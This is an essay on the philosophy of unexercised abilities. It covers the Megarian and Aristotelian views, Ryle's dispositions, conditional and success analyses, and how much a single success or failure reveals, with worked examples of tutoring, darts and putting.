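# Unexercised abilities, and whether a latent ability counts as one a person or an AI system has

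## Can someone have an ability they never use?

An ability is a power to do something, such as walking, speaking French or hitting a tennis serve. To exercise an ability is to use it. Most abilities go unused most of the time, and a sleeping pianist can still play the piano. Latent abilities, which people attribute to someone who has rarely or never exercised them, are harder cases. Philosophers disagree about whether such a claim can be true and what would make it true. The disagreement matters in practice because employers hire people for work they have never done, and people who test AI models have to decide what to conclude when a model fails a task under one set of instructions but succeeds under another.

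Suppose an accountant has never tutored anyone, but she remembers school fractions well, explains tax rules to clients every week and gets on with children. If her neighbour asked her this evening to help a twelve-year-old with fractions, the session would go well. Can she tutor now, before anyone asks? It is natural to answer "of course", or "who knows, she's never done it". These answers may not conflict, since the first is about what she can do and the second is about the evidence, but they are easy to confuse.

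Suppose a man is at the roadside with a flat bicycle tyre, a repair kit and a leaflet of instructions. He has never mended a puncture or watched anyone do it, but forty minutes later the tyre holds air. The mended tyre would look the same whether he could mend punctures all along and had never needed to, or had taught himself while using the leaflet.

### Abilities without opportunities

Part of the difficulty is that "can" may refer to either a general or a specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. A glass has no abilities because it is not an agent. Speaking French is an ability, but understanding it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. The same entry describes a well-trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a racquet and ball,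 she has everything she needs to serve, so she has the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general one, which is what people have in mind when they say she can serve.

Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says he is able to golf, though he has not golfed for years, but is not able to golf just now because he is in his office, which is too small. Kittle starts from J. L. Austin's earlier observation that people use "he can" in three ways. Sometimes they mean that someone has an ability, whether or not he has the opportunity to use it. Sometimes they mean that he has an opportunity, whether or not he has the ability to take it, and sometimes that he has both here and now. In the opportunity sense, a British citizen can apply for a British passport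 even if she would fill in the form badly.

The accountant lacks the specific ability to tutor this afternoon because she has no pupil in front of her, but so does a teacher of thirty years who is alone in her kitchen. The disputed question is whether the accountant has the general ability. The tennis player example is of limited help here, because the encyclopedia credits her with a general ability on the grounds that she has trained and has served many times before. Likewise, Mele used to play golf, and Kittle describes general abilities as learned, stable properties of an individual. Without such a history, general and specific abilities can still be distinguished, but the usual reason for crediting someone with a general ability no longer applies.

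It also matters which ability is in dispute. Kittle imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. All of them keep their abilities in a silent room. The abilities differ in the range of circumstances they cover, and those circumstances need not be actual. "She can tutor" is similarly incomplete until we specify whom she can tutor and in what subject. Taking one willing child through fractions is a far narrower ability than tutoring whoever turns up, and the accountant may well have the first but not the second.

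### The Megarians and Aristotle

The Megarians, a school of ancient Greek philosophers, held that a thing can act only while it is acting. A builder, for example, can build while he is building, but not after he puts down his tools. This view would settle both cases, because it implies that the accountant cannot tutor, and that the cyclist gains the ability to mend a puncture when he starts mending it and loses the ability when he finishes. One motive for the view is that use is the only direct evidence of an ability, and the Megarian refuses to believe in the ability when that evidence is missing.

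In *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 3), Aristotle argues against the Megarian view that people have an ability only while they are using it. To be a builder, he argues, is to be able to build, and building is an art. People acquire an art by learning it and lose it through forgetting, some accident or the passing of time. A builder who stops for lunch hasn't lost the art in any of these ways, and he doesn't relearn it before he starts work again. Yet if the Megarians are right, he loses the art when he stops and regains it when he resumes. They need to explain how he regains it, and there does not seem to be an explanation.

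Aristotle also argues from perception. A creature is blind if it lacks sight at a time when it would naturally have it. If sight exists only during seeing, then everyone who closes their eyes goes blind, and people will be "blind many times in the day", and deaf too. Nor will anything be hot or sweet when nobody is perceiving it, which commits the Megarians to Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things. Aristotle's last argument concerns change in general. If whatever is not happening is incapable of happening, then it will never happen, so someone who is sitting can never get up.

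A Megarian could reply to the argument about the builder that he keeps only his training over lunch and gains the power itself when he builds. Hikmet Unlu, drawing on Martin Heidegger's interpretation, says roughly that the Megarians think a capacity is present when someone enacts it, while Aristotle thinks it is present when someone possesses it. The Megarian reply fails against the argument from change, though on this description the two sides may seem to disagree only about what to call a capacity. If the seated man really cannot stand, his training will not enable him to get up. If his training does let him stand whenever he likes, then it is what everyone else means by being able to stand.

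These examples show that people keep abilities while they aren't using them, but they don't settle the accountant's case, because Aristotle's builder and the people who close their eyes have all used their abilities before. The argument about the builder even depends on his having acquired his art and not lost it since, which is why it is absurd to deny that he still has it at lunchtime. A Megarian could accept all these examples and still hold that no ability exists before its first use.

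Aristotle also offers a positive test: a thing is capable of doing something if its actually doing it involves nothing impossible. The test requires no history of having done it, so the accountant passes. But if "impossible" is taken in its widest sense, nearly everyone passes for nearly everything. It is possible for someone who knows no Finnish to recite a Finnish poem tonight by accidentally making the right sounds in the right order, but that person still lacks the ability to recite Finnish poetry.

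Aristotle's answer about powers that nobody has yet used depends on where the power comes from. Two chapters later, he separates innate powers, such as the senses, from those acquired by practice, such as flute-playing, or by learning. Acquired powers require previous exercise, but innate ones can exist before they are first used. Book 2 of his *Nicomachean Ethics* draws the same contrast. We had sight and hearing before we used them, whereas people become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. In chapter 8 of Theta, he notes that people think it impossible to be a builder without having built anything, or a harper without ever having played the harp.

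Nobody is born able to tutor, so this seems to imply that the accountant lacks the ability. But Aristotle sees a difficulty in his own position. If people learn the harp by playing it, then learners must be doing what they do not yet know how to do. He answers that a learner must already have some part of the knowledge. The accountant has many parts of what tutoring requires. She has worked out fractions, explained rules to confused people and noticed when they were only pretending to follow. Whether she has "previously exercised" the ability to tutor therefore depends on how finely one divides the activity, and Aristotle gives no rule for dividing it.

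### Dispositions that never show

The question is easier to answer for objects. A disposition, such as fragility, is a property that a thing has even when it does not show. Many glasses stand in a cupboard for decades without breaking, and nobody concludes that they are not fragile. Gilbert Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that glass "may be brittle without ever being shivered". To call it brittle is to claim that it would fly into fragments if anything ever struck or strained it.

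Ryle rejected the idea that words such as "know" and "clever" name hidden, private events in the mind, and he treated many of them as words for dispositions. On his view, a sleeping man can know French even if nothing involving French is going on in his mind. Saying that he knows French means that he will ordinarily cope if someone addresses him in French or shows him a French newspaper. This claim is loose, but Ryle did not consider that a flaw. People do not withdraw it when the man fails to respond because he is asleep, drunk or in a panic, or when he cannot follow a highly technical treatise.

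Ryle took seriously an objection that supports the Megarian view. Potentialities are nothing actual. A sleeping man either has some attribute or lacks it, and saying that he "can" read French seems to grant him the attribute while denying that it is actual. Ryle agreed that this objection defeats anyone who treats an ability as an extra, ghostly fact alongside the ordinary ones. But he thought that statements about abilities are "inference-tickets", which entitle whoever holds them to infer one fact from another. For example, someone who knows that John Doe knows French, and that he has read a telegram in French, may infer that he has understood it. A statement about an ability can entitle people to make such inferences even if nobody has made one yet.

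Ryle separated capacities from tendencies. Saying that someone tends to do something means that they probably will do it, or did, while saying that they can do it means only that we can't count on their not doing it. A habitual smoker who has never smoked is therefore a contradiction, or close to one, but a person can have a capacity they have never used. Ryle also held that knowing how to do something is a disposition that can be exercised in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in more or less one way. A person arguing intelligently meets new objections and makes connections that nobody had made before, so much of any intelligent performance is new even to an expert. If people were able to do only what they had done before, an experienced tutor would be unable to give most of their next lesson.

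Ryle did, however, see a difference between people and glasses. He observed that a puppy can swim without any teaching or practice, whereas saying that a person can swim implies that they have learned to and have not forgotten. Aristotle drew almost the same distinction. The puppy is a slightly better example than Aristotle's senses, because swimming is clearly an action and seeing may not be. It seems enough to establish that some never-exercised abilities exist, but it doesn't settle whether any of them are of the kind that people ordinarily have to learn.

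### What lasts between one use and the next

The most common view is that an agent has an unused ability because of some lasting state it is in. A glass has a certain structure whether or not anyone drops it, and that structure explains why it would break. Similarly, a builder at lunch keeps whatever his apprenticeship did to his memory, hands and nervous system. Kittle treats it as intuitive that people have general abilities because of their intrinsic properties, though he warns that the matter is not straightforward.

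Ryle insisted that to have a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state. Alston explains in *Dispositions and Occurrences* that, as Ryle understood the term, a purely dispositional statement cannot also report something occurring. Ryle argued that we often know that a wire conducts electricity, or that a man knows French, without having discovered any hidden process, so the hidden process adds nothing to what we were already entitled to infer.

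Ryle seems right about how we learn that someone has an ability, but less convincing about what having one consists in. Suppose two people are asleep and only one of them can read French. Both are silent, yet we can correctly infer that only one would understand a French page if awake. It would be very strange if nothing about the two of them while they sleep explained this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle belongs to a long line of philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine, who took a claim about a disposition to entail a claim about what the thing would do under certain conditions. One can accept this and still ask what makes the second claim true. A lasting state is the obvious candidate, and that state could be physical.

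An ability that nobody has used is harder to establish, though, because people can't observe the underlying state directly. They infer a builder's skill from the houses. An unbroken glass has no record of its own, but thousands of others like it have smashed, and glasses from one factory are so alike that people can infer it is fragile too. The accountant has no record as a tutor, and adults who can do fractions differ far more than wine glasses do, so other people's tutoring is weaker evidence about her. Her explaining, arithmetic and patience are evidence that she has the component skills, but somebody still has to judge whether together they amount to an ability to tutor.

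The cyclist's case raises a different worry, about how much must be in place before someone counts as having an ability. He could read, follow a diagram and work with his hands, and these lasting capacities surely explain how he mended the tyre. They might amount to an ability to mend punctures, or equally to an ability to find out how to mend one. A complete description of his brain as he opened the leaflet would not decide between the two, because the question is what we should count as the ability.

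### Has done it, would do it, could learn it

Ryle's own examples come close to laying out the possible answers. John Doe can swim, for he has learned and not forgotten. "You" can swim when you try hard: you have understood the instructions, but you manage it only by applying your whole mind. Richard Roe can swim if he is willing to learn. At the moment he flounders however hard he tries, but it would be wrong to predict that he will still be floundering after some lessons. Ordinary English uses "can" for all of these people, and Ryle's point was that it gives different information about each. Loosened a little, so that they apply to more than swimming, they suggest three places to set the threshold for having an ability:

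- the person has done it;
- the person would do it if they tried, which in its strict form philosophers call the conditional analysis;
- the person could learn to do it.

If a person must have done something to count as able to do it, the accountant cannot tutor, and the cyclist could not mend a puncture until he had mended one. This threshold is the easiest to check, but it oddly implies that anyone who does something for the first time, including Ryle's puppy, does it without being able to. If a person only needs to be able to learn it, the accountant and the cyclist both qualify, but so does Richard Roe while he is drowning, and so do most adults for most of what other adults do.

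The middle threshold fits the accountant's case well, since that case assumes the hour would go well if she tried. It applies less clearly to the cyclist, who succeeded when he tried but took forty minutes and read the leaflet along the way. He could mend punctures before he had any idea how if all of that counts as trying, but not if it counts as learning. In the second case, the threshold needs a limit on how much a person can learn during an attempt before it counts as a lesson.

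## Is being able to do something the same as succeeding if you tried?

Philosophers have defended the middle threshold for a long time, mostly while arguing about free will. David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power of acting or not acting as the will determines: if we choose to move, we may, and if we choose to stay at rest, we may do that too. G. E. Moore argued in 1912 that someone could have acted otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. The same idea works as an account of ability in general. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the conditional analysis is roughly this:

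> A person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried to do it.

The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims. The first is that anyone who would succeed if they tried has the ability, which makes the condition sufficient. The second is that anyone who has the ability would succeed if they tried, which makes the condition necessary.

The analysis suits unexercised abilities because it makes ability depend on what would happen if the person tried, with the past serving only as evidence. Philosophers usually work this out with a method that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. We imagine the situation most like the actual one except that the person tries, and ask whether they succeed. For the accountant, this means imagining the neighbour's child at her kitchen table and leaving her knowledge, her patience and the rest of the evening as they are.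 If the session goes well, she can tutor today, even if nobody ever asks her to. The analysis also gives the right answer for most everyday actions. For example, most people would succeed if they tried to raise an arm, but not if they tried to lift a car. Anyone who thinks the analysis is false therefore has to explain why it gets so many cases right.

### People who cannot try

In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of sweets that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since nothing is wrong with his hands. But he cannot choose to, so he is unable to touch one. This means that someone can lack an ability even if they would succeed if they chose to act.

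Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, are not completely convinced that someone with such a phobia would take the sweet if he tried. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, thinks it unclear whether a phobia stops people from forming the intention, and prefers the example of a patient in a coma. The patient cannot raise her arm, but in the nearest situation in which she tries to, she is awake and the arm goes up. Similarly, a thoroughly brainwashed cult member cannot leave the cult, though he would leave if he ever formed the intention.

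An obvious repair is to add that the person must also be able to try. This explains one ability by another, so we still need to explain what it is to be able to try. Applying the analysis again doesn't help, because it only tells us that someone is able to try if they would try if they tried to try. Moore did suggest something like this about choosing. Donald Davidson proposed replacing "tried" with the person's desires and beliefs, so that someone can do a thing intentionally if they would do it whenever their desires and beliefs gave them reason to. But Lehrer's sweet-hater is a counterexample to this version too, being incapable of having the desire.

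The problem is especially relevant to abilities people have never used, because one reason people never do something is that they are unable to try. Suppose a man knows fractions and explains things well, but is so afraid of a pupil watching him that he could never begin a lesson. If he would do well once he got started, the conditional analysis puts him in the same position as the accountant, though a parent looking for a tutor would not.

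### The missed putt

A good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because she did try, so the closest situation in which she tries is the actual one. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that she lacked the ability to make the putt. If she had it, then "she would succeed if she tried" is not a necessary condition for ability either.

A defender of the analysis can reply that it concerns only specific abilities. The golfer was not in a position to sink that putt at that moment, but she kept her general ability to sink putts like it. This may save the analysis, but it would then no longer cover general abilities, and the accountant's ability to tutor, if she has it, is a general one. Jaster argues that the analysis fails badly for general abilities. A gymnast standing on a rocking boat still has the general ability to do a handstand,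 but in the nearest situation where he tries to do one, he is still on the boat and falls over.

Another reply, which Bruce Aune suggested in 1963, is that the person would succeed if they tried *and nothing interfered*. Most people probably have something like this in mind when they first hear the analysis, and feel that the missed putt is an unfair counterexample. But it is hard to say what counts as interference. A cramp, a panic attack, a weight tied to the feet or a crowded pool can each stop a good swimmer from swimming, and no list of such obstacles would be complete. If "interference" means whatever stops the person from succeeding, then everyone can do everything, since everyone succeeds when nothing stops them.

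Jaster adds a second difficulty. Two darts players might each hit the bull's-eye seven times in ten but miss under completely different conditions, so that one always hits when the other misses. Defining each player's ability by listing the conditions that have to be absent gives them two different abilities, although we would naturally say they share one.

People can also do some things only when they aren't trying to. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of David, who is healthy and can breathe normally for the next five minutes. If he tried to, he would concentrate on his breath and breathe abnormally.

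### Glasses that turn to steel

Ryle's account of brittle glass has the same form as the conditional analysis, and it also fails, for reasons that have nothing to do with minds or choices. Imagine a crystal glass that would turn to steel if anything were about to strike it. It is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. Philosophers call this kind of interference, which changes the object just as the test begins, a fink. An ordinary crystal glass packed in foam stays fragile, but the foam absorbs the blow. The foam is a mask, which keeps the disposition from showing without removing it.

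These examples suggest that the golfer's case is a problem for conditional analyses but doesn't undermine the link between ability and trying. In 2008 Michael Fara proposed analysing abilities directly in terms of dispositions. On his account, someone is able to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try to in those circumstances. The golfer can have this disposition and still miss, just as the packed glass can be fragile and survive. A gust of wind or a moment's distraction masks her ability without removing it.

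Fara's account handles the missed putt better than the conditional analysis does, and it needs no list of obstacles. It is less clear that it handles the red sweets. Fara argues that it does, but Randolph Clarke expresses doubts in a 2009 reply. Clarke also objects more generally that, even if my competence is unimpaired, there is an ordinary sense in which I am unable to act if something would stop me when I tried, and it is not up to me whether that thing is there or whether it would stop me. For example, a champion swimmer with her legs tied together is still a competent swimmer, but somebody drowning nearby would be right to think that she can't swim out to them.

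Fara can answer that the swimmer has lost a specific ability but kept a general one, and that his account is about the general one. I think we should accept this answer for the swimmer, because the rope is plainly separate from her.

The dispositional account is harder to apply when the obstacle is part of the person. Suppose the frightened man does sit down with a pupil, and his mind goes blank every time. We could say that fear masks his ability to tutor, or that fear makes him unable to tutor, and the account does not determine which description is correct.

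Other critics also find the account incomplete. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, argues that any such analysis must distinguish local abilities from global ones, and that Fara and his allies go wrong by neglecting the difference. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, considers two candidates for the relevant disposition, to do what one intends and to succeed in what one does, and concludes that neither works as a general account of ability.

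### Trying something else

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but change what the person has to try. On their account, someone can do a thing if and only if there is some "practically available" action such that they would do the thing if they tried that action. Suppose Jones, a skilled golfer, aims to the left of a tree, and a freak gust blows his ball off course. If he had aimed to the right, he would have made the shot. Aiming to the right was available to him, so he was able to make the shot even though he tried and missed. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. The man with the phobia cannot take a red sweet, because taking one is not practically available to him.

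The answer now depends mostly on what "practically available" means. To explain it, the paper describes a grid of a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. Lizzie may press one button, but she does not know which one wins. The winner is the seventh button, which she can certainly press, yet most people hesitate to say that she can win the prize. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore propose that an action is normally available only if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of reaching the goal. That requires knowing that the action would achieve the goal, and Lizzie does not know this about pressing the seventh button.

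A bystander who knows the answer might still say, "She can win, she just has to press the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues accept this as a second, objective reading of "can", which depends on the facts rather than on what she knows. Skill matters on both readings. A poor golfer who knew everything about the wind would probably still miss, so he is not able to make Jones's shot on either reading. This helps in thinking about unused abilities, because it separates people who lack only information from people who would fail even if they had it.

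The account still relies on the notion of ability, because what it is reasonable for someone to decide on depends partly on what they are able to do. Mandelkern and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to elucidate ability, not to reduce it to something else. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, object that the best recent theories of this type take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and they suspect that no conditional account will ever succeed. Their objection is serious for a theory of what ability ultimately is, but it matters less for deciding whether the accountant can tutor, since nobody doubts that she can speak, listen and draw a circle cut into eighths.

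### Success in enough situations

All the accounts so far have trouble with the fact that abilities come in degrees. A golfer who would make a putt nine times in ten is better at it than one who would make it six times in ten, but asking what would happen in the single nearest situation cannot show this. Mandelkern and colleagues deal with general abilities by asking whether their condition holds in a suitable proportion of normal circumstances. Jaster builds her whole account on proportions. On her success view, a person has an ability to do something if and only if they do it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. (She refers to intending because trying is arguably an action, and we would then need an account of the ability to try.)

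Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from a person's track record, which is the proportion of their actual attempts that succeeded. A track record is good evidence of the modal success rate, but the ability depends on the rate. Someone who has never tried has no track record but may still have a high modal success rate.

Suppose that in 100 relevant situations the accountant intends to take a twelve-year-old through an hour of fractions, and she would succeed in 70 of them. If a neighbour who wants informal help would be satisfied with a 60% success rate, the accountant has the ability by that standard. If a school requires 80%, she lacks it by the school's standard, even though nothing about her is different.

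The result also depends on which situations we count. Suppose the 100 situations divide like this:

| Pupils | Situations | Successful lessons | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Willing | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Unwilling | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

If we count only willing pupils, and the neighbour's child is one, the accountant passes even the school's threshold, but she fails both thresholds if we count only unwilling pupils.

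Quality can matter as well. Jaster offers a simple model that scores each attempt from 0 for a failure to 1 for an ideal performance, then combines the average score with the success rate, weighting each by how much it matters. Suppose 20 of the accountant's 70 successful lessons are excellent and score 1, and the other 50 are mediocre and score 0.4. Her average score across all 100 situations is 0.4. If reliability and quality matter equally, her combined score is half of 0.7 plus half of 0.4, or 0.55. This is below the neighbour's 60%, which she passed when we counted only successes.

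The success view gives sensible answers in the cases where the conditional analysis fails. The golfer who misses still has the ability, because the miss is one failure among many successes. The two darts players have the same ability because they have the same success rate, even though they miss under different conditions. If we count only situations in which the coma patient is in a coma, she never intends to raise her arm, so she has no success rate and lacks the ability. To deal with cases like David's breathing, Jaster allows the relevant intention to be an intention to do something else.

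On the success view, whether somebody has an ability depends partly on the interests of whoever is talking about them, and one might object to that. Those interests determine which success rate is relevant and how high it has to be. But once we have specified the pupils and what counts as a good lesson, the accountant's rate is a fact about her, and people can be wrong about it. A more serious difficulty is that the view gives no method for finding the rate of someone who has never tried, so we still have only the indirect evidence of her component skills.

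### Seat, shape and situation

When an ability goes unused, it often helps to say what is missing. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, in *Judgment and Agency* (2015), divides a complete competence into three layers: seat, shape and situation. In his example of driving, the seat is the basic skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps while asleep or drunk. To be in the right shape, she also has to be awake, sober and alert. To be in the right situation, she needs suitable surroundings, such as a road with a decent surface and enough light.

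A tennis player without a racquet has the skill (the "seat") and is in a condition to use it (the "shape"), but isn't in the right situation. A famous juggler in a coma has at most the seat, which is why it makes sense to say both that he can juggle and that he can't. In Jaster's terms, we reach these two answers by counting different possible situations. If we keep only his training fixed, we include situations in which he is awake and juggling, but we exclude them if we also keep the coma fixed.

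The accountant is awake and sober, and a pupil could be at her table within the hour, so her shape and situation are not in doubt, but it is uncertain whether she has the seat. Sosa's layers help locate this uncertainty, but they don't specify how much skill she must already have for it to count as a seat for tutoring.

### Someone who has never tried

All of these accounts allow a person to have an ability she has never tried to use, but they disagree about when she has it. On the conditional analysis, the accountant can tutor the child tonight if tonight's session would go well. If he has a fever and could not take anything in, she cannot tutor him tonight, which is odd because she may be able to tomorrow without having changed. For Fara, the fever only masks her ability, provided that she has the right disposition. For Jaster, tonight is one of the 30 situations in which she fails, and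 she may still have the ability because she succeeds in the other 70.

The cyclist is a better test of Mandelkern and colleagues' account. He does not know which movements will mend his tyre, but he knows that following the leaflet is a way to mend it. If he tried to follow it, he would succeed, so on this account he is able to mend the tyre even before he reads the leaflet. If the leaflet blows away, his position is more like Lizzie's. A passing mechanic could truthfully say that the cyclist can mend the tyre and just has to find the hole, roughen the rubber and glue on a patch, but the cyclist doesn't know that himself. On the success view, whether he can mend it also depends on the leaflet, because he will succeed far more often when he has it.

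The frightened man would tutor well if he could begin, so the conditional analysis implies that he can tutor. The accounts of Mandelkern and colleagues and of Jaster imply that he cannot, as long as we treat his fear as a fixed part of his situation. But suppose he lost his fear and then gave a good lesson without having learned anything new about fractions or children. It would be natural to say that he had been able to teach fractions all along and that fear had stopped him. Jaster's account can also explain this, by counting the situations in which he is not afraid.

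## What does a single success or failure prove?

A single success or failure doesn't always show whether someone has an ability. People sometimes succeed by luck, and someone who fails can nearly always blame something other than a lack of ability. Still, a success seems to prove much more than a failure. If the frightened man gives one good lesson on fractions, it seems that he can teach them, because he just did. J. L. Austin thought this was true simply because of what the words mean. Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* quotes his remark that a golfer's ability to sink a putt "follows merely from the premise" that he sinks it. A missed putt seems to prove much less, because good golfers miss easy ones.

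### Kenny's darts player and his pack of cards

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and cannot do it again. Kenny denied that this player had the ability to hit the bull. He also claimed that he could not spell "seize". He could never remember whether it was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and half the time he guessed right. He thought that when he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly without having the ability to spell it.

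His other well-known example is a pack of cards. Someone who cannot see the faces can pick a card that is either red or black on request, since every card is one or the other. But he cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one.

These cases are a problem for the view that ability is a kind of possibility. On that view, someone can do a thing if they do it in at least one possible situation that fits the relevant facts about them. Whatever actually happens is possible, so the view implies that the darts player was able to hit the bull. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of the view can avoid this result with a weaker logic, in which the actual situation does not automatically count as one of the relevant possibilities.

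The card example is harder to deal with. Take a possible situation in which the man picks a card that is red or black. If the card is red in that situation, the view implies that he is able to pick a red card. If it is black, the view implies that he is able to pick a black one. Either way, the view implies that he has an ability that Kenny says he lacks. This reasoning is valid even in the weakest standard logic of possibility.

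Mark Brown replied in 1988 by considering sets of possible situations instead of single ones. Roughly, someone can do a thing if they have it in their power to bring about a set of situations in which they always do it. Drawing a card from a full pack has 52 possible outcomes. The card is red or black in all 52, so the man can pick a card that is red or black. It is red in only 26, and nothing else he could do would guarantee a red card, so he can't pick a red one. Later versions of this reply require only that he succeed reliably enough in nearby situations, which brings them close to Jaster's success view. On her view, he picks a red card in half of the situations in which he intends to, so he lacks the ability only if the standard is higher than half.

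### Being able to do it this once

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, points out that Kenny treats two separate questions as one. Everyone agrees that hitting the bull once at darts does not show that a player can hit it in general. Philosophers disagree about whether the player had the specific ability to hit the bull on that throw.

Once a darts player has hit the bull, Boylan finds it hard to deny that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bull on this shot, but I will." Yet before the throw, "I can hit the bull on this shot" is a strong claim, and a small chance of success doesn't make it true.

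Boylan describes a darts player who never misses the board but regularly hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top half when he aims for the bottom. On this throw, he will certainly hit one half or the other. If doing something entails being able to do it, then either he can hit the top on this throw or he can hit the bottom, but he isn't entitled to claim either ability. By the same reasoning, if we divide the board into a million numbered regions, there must be a particular region that he can hit, which is not a believable claim for such a player to make.

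Boylan's solution is that the future is open in a way the past is not. Before the throw, nothing settles where the dart will land, so it is neither true nor false that the player can hit the top half. If it lands there, he can truly say afterwards that he was able to hit it. We can therefore infer from a success that the person was able to do it, but that inference couldn't have helped anyone decide beforehand whether to rely on them.

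Mandelkern, who wrote *Agentive Modals* with Boylan and Schultheis, now thinks that success entails specific ability. He imagines Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye with about one dart in a thousand, and asks how likely she is to be able to hit it at three o'clock. He answers 0.1%, which matches his informal polling. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, because everyone knows that Susie has no real control over where her darts go.

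People seem to judge the chance that she can hit the bull separately from the chance that she will. Mandelkern tests this by supposing that there is only a 50% chance that she will throw at all. The chance that she will hit the bull then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it seems to stay at 0.1%. He treats Kenny's cards in the same way. "Alice can draw a red card" has a 50% chance of being true, and people hesitate to assert it because they don't know whether it's true.

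Mandelkern's evidence consists of judgements about English sentences, with a few checks in Hindi and French, and a larger survey might find less agreement. But even if he is right, a single success guarantees only the ability to do that thing on that occasion, so Susie's bull is no reason to choose her for a darts team.

### The safe

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, 448-961-5237. Nothing prevents her from dialling those ten digits. In one sense she can open the safe, because she can do something that would open it. Schwarz calls this an effective ability. In a stronger and more natural sense she can't, because she doesn't know which digits to dial. This stronger kind, which Schwarz calls a transparent ability, requires knowing what one would have to do. Advising Maisy to dial 448-961-5237 would make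 sense, but advising her to open the safe would be pointless.

Schwarz requires control only for transparent abilities, though philosophers sometimes cite him as requiring it for ability in general, and by control he means a kind of knowledge. Luck is enough for an effective ability. In his 2021 post *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz accepts that he can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess in this weak sense, because he only has to move the pieces in a certain way. He is less sure whether a program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace*. People rarely want to know about effective ability, because it is so easy to have.

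Transparent ability also requires less knowledge than one might expect. Schwarz imagines Dotty, who is in a room with one unlocked door and wrongly believes that it is locked. She can open it, even though she thinks she can't, because she knows how she would go about it if it were possible. The accountant may likewise doubt that she could teach a child anything and still know how she would begin.

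In *Agents' Abilities* (2003), Alfred Mele draws a related distinction. People have the simple ability to do whatever they actually do, so someone who rolls a six was able to roll a six. An ability to do something intentionally requires some control over the result. Mele also describes a more reliable kind of ability, which he associates with promising. If Maisy guesses the combination, she had the simple ability to open the safe, but she was in no position to promise that she would.

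Mandelkern doubts that "can" has a separate sense that requires control. If it did, "There's no chance that Susie will be able to hit the bull, but she might hit it" should sound sensible, and he thinks it doesn't. His closest case to the safe is much like Lizzie's grid. One of ten buttons turns on an autopilot, and Jim doesn't know which. "Jim can turn it on" has two readings, and it isn't simply false on either. If people think of him as simply pressing a button, they may judge that there is a one-in-ten chance that he can turn it on. If they think of him as pressing the right one, they may judge that he certainly can.

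Mandelkern uses the account in *Agentive Modals* to explain the two readings as differences in which actions count as available. He admits that this may predict too many readings. For example, grouping the buttons in pairs should produce a reading on which the chance is 50%, but nobody seems to hear it.

Mandelkern's treatment of Jim, applied to Maisy, implies that there is one chance in ten billion that she can open the safe, whereas Schwarz holds that in the transparent sense she can't. The disagreement hardly matters for this safe, but it would for a lock with two buttons. Mandelkern may well be right about the English word. Even so, whether a person knows the combination matters to anyone who needs the safe opened tonight and has to choose whom to ask.

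### How much one result tells an observer

People usually watch someone succeed or fail because they want to know what to expect next time. How much they learn depends on how often people with the ability succeed and how often people without it succeed anyway. Suppose that the rates for three of the earlier examples are as follows:

| Task | Success rate with the ability | Success rate without it | One success favours having the ability by | One failure favours lacking it by |
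|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hitting the bull | 70% | 0.1% | 700 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Holing an easy putt | 90% | 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Spelling "seize" | 99% | 50% | 2 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

The last two columns come from dividing one rate by the other. For example, good putters miss 10% of the time and poor ones 50%, so a poor putter is five times as likely to miss. Austin's impression that success proves more than failure is right for hitting the bull but not for putting. It fits spelling even less, since anyone might guess "seize" correctly, but people who know the word hardly ever get it wrong.

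A single hit may not show that a dart player is good, even if a good player is 700 times as likely as a novice to hit the bull. Suppose a thousand strangers each throw one dart. One of them hits the bull 70% of the time, and the other 999 are novices who each hit it 0.1% of the time. On average, the good player contributes 0.7 of a hit and the novices contribute about one in total, so someone who has just hit the bull has only a 41% chance of being the good player. Boylan makes the same point without numbers, saying that a hit should make people less confident that the player is terrible, unless they have good independent information that he is.

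The harder a performance is to produce by accident, the less plausible luck is as an explanation. Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds only once, but that was enough to show he had the ability, because nobody runs that fast by luck. If Maisy opened the safe at the first attempt, a bystander should conclude that she knew the combination. An hour of tutoring is more like these cases than like a dart throw. The accountant would have to notice what the child had misunderstood, think of another way to explain it and check whether the explanation had worked, probably several times.

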